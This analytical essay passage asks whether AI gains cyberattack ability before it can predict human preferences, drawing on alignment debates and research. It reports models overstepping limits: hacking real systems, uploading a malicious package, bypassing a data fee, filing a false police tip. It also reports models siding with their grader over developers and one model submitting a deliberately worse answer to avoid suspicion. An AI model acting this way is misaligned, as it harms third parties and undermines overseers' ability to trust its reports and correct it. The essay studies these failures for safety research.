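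Skills can improve at different rates even within cybersecurity. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate on Irregular's individual challenges rose from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% for evading detection, which had more room to improve.

General ability seems to matter much more for predicting some populations' preferences than others'. It explained 60% of the variation in how well models predicted Canadians' survey answers, but about 6% for Pakistanis. If a single ability drove everything, the pattern should have been clearer.

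Even if the objection were entirely right, there could still be an interval between the two thresholds. In the index formula, a common C still leaves each test with its own difficulty D, and each threshold with its own required success rate. A student's general mathematical ability drives performance in both arithmetic and calculus, but the student still learns arithmetic first. The objection would, however, affect how far developers could alter the order. In a deep world, extra spending on preference data would do little to change it, because H and P would depend on how much general ability each requires. In a contingent world, developers could bring P forward by working on preference modeling.

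Epoch AI proposes telling the two worlds apart by finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on and checking whether its scores follow the general index. New human preference data would suit this well. Researchers could test several generations of models on the same few thousand new comparisons, covering typical raters, individuals and experts, and run the same models on a cyber range. This would also provide results on both tasks from the same models, which are mostly missing now.

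## What an interval would and would not imply for safety

For several kinds of cyberattack, AI seems to have crossed the harm threshold before it could reliably predict individual people's choices. How worrying that is depends partly on who chooses the harm. In misuse, a person decides to do something harmful and gets AI to help, whereas in misalignment, the AI itself pursues something its developers or users don't want. Anthropic calls one form of misalignment "agentic misalignment", in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker.

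An AI system can also do harm by misjudging what people want. An interval makes this kind of harm more likely, but it matters much less for misuse. Such mistakes are also only part of the worry about misalignment.

### Misuse

Suppose a gang asks an AI system to help it break into a hospital's network. It is already obvious what the gang and the patients want. Predicting its user's wishes more accurately would, if anything, make the system more useful to the gang. Protecting the patients requires a model that refuses and safeguards that hold when the gang tries to get around them.

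Better prediction could still make refusals more precise. A hospital's security engineer and a criminal may both ask how to exploit the same flaw, and a developer who can't tell them apart has to help both or refuse both. When Peng and colleagues corrected their reward model to favor justified refusals, it became much less likely to favor helpful answers to harmless requests. A model that could infer a user's purpose might reduce this side effect. But criminals lie about their purposes, so inferring them is harder than predicting the choices of cooperative survey participants.

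The developer of a closed model can also limit what users get. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 openly passes cybersecurity and biology requests to a less powerful model, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Another restriction, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, weakened some of Fable 5's answers without telling the user. Critics objected that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them it won't. When a hidden restriction like this applies, a poor answer doesn't mean the model failed to work out what the user wanted.

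Safeguards have to hold against repeated attempts. GPT-6 Astra had a 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's tests. At that rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. The true figure may be much lower, because real attempts resemble each other and a company can close the account, but relying on refusals alone would still be unwise.

Measures like these only delay someone who can use an open-weight model instead. The delay is roughly the time by which open-weight models trail closed ones, and it matters more for misuse than the interval between H and P. Even if AI had crossed every preference threshold years before H, a criminal could still use an unprotected model for an attack.

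### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Misalignment is where the order of the thresholds first seemed important. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make people at MIRI more optimistic, because a problem they had expected to be hard was turning out to be fairly easy. He distinguished three abilities:

- An AI understands what people value.
- People can get from it a usable judgment of how good or bad an outcome is.
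- The AI tries to bring about the outcomes that people value.

Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about them. He argued that people could use its judgments. An AI that merely understood people might lie or stay silent, but anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. GPT-4 also generally did what people meant, not just what they literally said. In a 2017 talk, Soares had illustrated the danger of taking instructions literally with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. Barnett expected near-future AI to avoid that mistake.

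Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the hard problem is getting an AI to prefer what people approve of, which is separate from getting it to predict their approval. He argues that the complexity of human values matters because developers have only unreliable control over an AI's preferences, and complex preferences are harder to instill than simple ones.

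Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, asked how anyone would use GPT-4's judgments to align a more powerful system. Another critic compared the idea to having the AI phone a random person and ask what is good. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

Later results, such as GPT-4.5's estimates of everyday social norms, support Barnett on ordinary cases. But Barnett also suggested that people could, in principle, connect an AI judge to a system that searches for the outcomes it rates highest. That risks overoptimization, since a search through a million plans might find one that even an average person would wrongly approve. So AI judgments may be good enough to screen out a plainly bad plan without being good enough for a search to maximize.

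In their reply, MIRI's researchers conceded that they hadn't expected AI to understand language so well so early. If AI can make usable judgments about human preferences well before it can resist correction, developers have time to try connecting those judgments to its decisions. Preference tests can't show whether they would succeed, because that depends on training.

### Replies to Belrose and Pope

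Belrose and Pope went further than Barnett and argued that AI would learn to act on human values before it became extremely dangerous. Soares replied that understanding human values differs from caring about them. He also expected an AI's motives to match people's wishes in training and then diverge as it gained abilities and met new situations. He compared this to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce. People understood reproduction but cared about other things, so they invented birth control.

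Belrose and Pope were reassured by developers' full access to a network's parameters, but Soares expected researchers studying those parameters to learn how to make AI more capable before they learned how to align it.

Pope rejected the comparison with evolution, arguing that evolution differs from machine learning in exactly the ways that explain the human outcome. This is a fair objection to using birth control as evidence, but it doesn't show that AI motives will stay stable.

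In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a takeover by uncontrolled AI is likely even if controlling AI has an easy technical solution, because some people wouldn't use the solution. Someone who badly wants better solar cells, or victory in a war, may build an AI that pursues that goal relentlessly. Others may think it wrong to build AI that only serves people, or may want to see what happens. The result would then depend on how well everyone else could defend themselves.

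This reply doesn't depend on which threshold comes first. It also makes misuse and misalignment harder to distinguish, since the builder may intend no harm and still create an AI that causes a great deal of it.

Byrnes's other objection was that Belrose and Pope drew their evidence from language models, so it might not carry over to AI trained differently. A system that keeps learning while it works could change after its developers had tested it. It could also reach an important conclusion just by thinking, which would make controlling what it sees less useful. Belrose answered that the argument holds for any AI with a network that its developers adjust directly. The developers could let it keep learning during their experiments, interrupt its reasoning, or return it to an earlier state.

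The most capable models in 2026 are still language models, but reinforcement learning has become a larger part of their training, so Byrnes's objection partly applies to them. Evidence from 2023 about how easily models pick up human values is weaker when applied to newer models trained extensively with reinforcement learning.

### Could safe AI have strange values?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will give AI a complicated mix of alien drives, and that a superintelligence would use its power to satisfy them, creating a world almost worthless to people. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks the drives may well be alien, and that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals would probably end badly.

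But he thinks developers need an AI that follows instructions safely, not one with long-term goals that people would be happy to see it pursue without limit. The most important motives for this are those that make the AI reject harmful or power-seeking actions, whatever the expected outcome. It can have those motives without sharing people's long-term goals.

Carlsmith thinks motives of this kind leave more room for error. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes that no person would. Similarly, an AI could safely refuse to seize power for a strange reason, as long as that reason leads it to refuse in every dangerous situation it actually meets.

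If he is right, safety doesn't require AI to reach the most demanding preference thresholds. An agent would have to recognize when it lacks permission and stop, and do so very consistently, but it wouldn't have to predict which of two new research plans experts would favor.

Carlsmith warns that an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover, or might fake good behavior during training. Alien motives would also make it harder for people to predict how an AI will act in unfamiliar situations, where the first failure could be catastrophic. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AI that is smarter than people, and hopes developers will move quickly to something better.

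### Mistakes and disregard in the 2026 incidents

Recent incidents provide some evidence on whether models stop when they lack permission. Researchers can test whether a model mispredicted people's wishes or disregarded them by rerunning it with clearer information about those wishes. If it stops this time, it had probably mispredicted them, but if it carries on, better prediction wouldn't have helped much.

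In September 2026, Anthropic applied this kind of test to incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A search of about 481 million transcripts found four incidents, and Anthropic analyzed three in depth.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the company was reachable from the exercise network and had a name similar to the fictional target's. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This looks mainly like a mistake about permission, though a careful agent would have checked before attacking a real company.

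Claude Mythos 5 is a clearer case of disregard. It uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Stronger evidence that it was not led it to acknowledge possible real-world harm more often, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

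Separate copies of Mythos 5 were also much more likely to recognize a real system from the same evidence when Anthropic showed them individual outputs without the preceding task. The model could apparently make the right judgment but reasoned itself out of it when that judgment would have ended its task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and describes the willingness to continue despite possible harm as reckless.

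The third model, an internal research model, falls somewhere between the two. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped once it discovered the truth. In most reruns, however, the model continued the attack, so a simple mistake may not explain its behavior.

These incidents were rare among the transcripts Anthropic searched, most of which gave models no similar opportunity. Such behavior was far more common in a separate UK AISI test, where internet access was deliberately enabled and the cyber safeguards were off. In that test, Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

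Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less severe cases. They include running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and attributed most of the behavior to persistence, meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it can't finish a task as given.

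The fee case is hard to explain as a failure to predict what people want. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Mythos 5, while helping a researcher with a statistics project, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying. The fee made it fairly clear what the agency wanted. The model may have served the researcher's immediate goal, but it disregarded the agency's wishes. Most preference tests measure only what the user or rater wants, so they would miss this conflict.

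In the case that gave the article its title, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a police form with an invented sighting. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't cover forms in general. Anthropic thought the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone.

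Accurate preference modeling should help where instructions leave a gap like this. But almost anyone could predict that detectives don't want invented tips, and Haiku 4.5 probably could have predicted it too if prompted. The most likely explanation is that it never made the prediction. Anthropic hasn't published a rerun that would test this.

Of the cases described here, only the Opus 4.7 attack looks mainly like a wrong prediction about what people wanted. In most of the others, the model either had good evidence of people's wishes or could easily have worked them out. These few cases came to light because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how common each cause is, but they do show that better prediction alone wouldn't prevent such incidents.

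### When a model sides with its grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. The scores are supposed to reflect what users and developers want, but a model might learn to aim for the score itself. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, raised this possibility in a comment on Byrnes's essay. Marks agreed that AI should have little trouble imitating human value judgments. But if people pressed a thumbs-up button whenever they were happy during training, the model could learn either to make people happy or to get the button pressed, since both would earn the same reward.

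*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences.

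The researchers had to change both sets of wishes because, if the documents described only the grader, a well-meaning model might infer that users wanted the same thing. When the two conflict, the model has to choose which to satisfy. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party.

In one test, a model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

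| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader in both columns. The odds of a broken promise were roughly twice as high in the left column as in the right for the early version, and nearly 70 times as high for the late version. Tests of neutral coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, showed a similar trend. As training continued, the models sided more with the grader against users and leadership, but their choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

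Ignorance doesn't easily explain this, because the late version had learned both parties' wishes from the documents and its written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the conflict. The models didn't always recall the documents' claims during tasks, and the documents may have differed in ways the researchers missed. But poor recall should weaken the effect, so it is unlikely to explain one this large. The result is good evidence that the late version acted against what it had learned its developers wanted. It doesn't show that the released o3 did the same, since that model also went through safety training.

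Højmark and colleagues note that models can also be wrong about what a grader rewards, and that further training usually reduces these errors. In their experiments, further training also increased the tendency to side with the grader. A developer who saw only improving scores couldn't tell whether a model was learning what people want or what the grader rewards.

This is a problem for Pope's claim that values are easy to connect to decisions. The o3 versions had learned a lot about people, yet more training connected their decisions more closely to something other than human values. Pope could answer that these versions had no safety training and that the grader was rewarding the wrong things. That defense is reasonable, but it means the outcome depends on how developers train their models, not on a natural order in which AI learns values first.

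Accurate prediction of people can help a model hide what it has done. In a case that Højmark and colleagues cite from Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model got hold of a task's correct answers without permission. It sensibly predicted that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so it submitted a deliberately worse solution.

### What changes during an interval

If AI has crossed H but not P, developers shouldn't let an agent with dangerous skills act on its own guesses about what people want. They can instead set explicit limits, require the agent to ask before serious actions, and use separate systems to block actions outside the permitted scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such system, which blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

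These measures also help against disregard if they don't rely on the model's account of what it is doing. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in the September incidents. But monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

Once AI crosses P, developers could reasonably let it fill more of the gaps in its instructions. They couldn't safely remove the other protections, because the tests for P would show only that the model knows what people want.

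An interval for cyberattacks also does not mean that Bostrom's window for giving AI the right values has closed. That window closes when AI can stop people from changing its goals, which is much harder than taking over a test network. In the September incidents, the models kept to their assigned exercises and did not try to hide their actions. Developers still seem able to change how models behave. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

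### Persuasion

The ability to do harm through persuasion includes the ability to predict people. A fraudster's chatbot could tailor its approach to what it predicts a person hopes for, fears and finds convincing. Progress toward P could therefore bring this kind of H closer, so it makes little sense to hope that P comes first.

So far, personalization seems to add less to persuasion than feared. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved toward its position were 81% higher than in debates between people. Without those facts, GPT-4 did not clearly outperform human debaters.

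*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found that personalization had only a small effect. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants, and personalization changed people's views by less than one additional percentage point on average. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts increased it by up to 27%. Supplying a lot of information was the most effective approach. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

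The larger study deserves more weight on the average effect, at least for political conversations with the models of early 2025. Its result may partly reflect how poorly models predicted individuals at the time. The Columbia digital twins were given more than 500 of each person's answers, yet their predictions only weakly distinguished one person from another, so a chatbot given a few personal details had little basis for tailoring its arguments. Neither study tested fraud or companion chatbots, where personalization may matter more. Over many months of conversation, a companion chatbot can learn which approaches work on a particular person.
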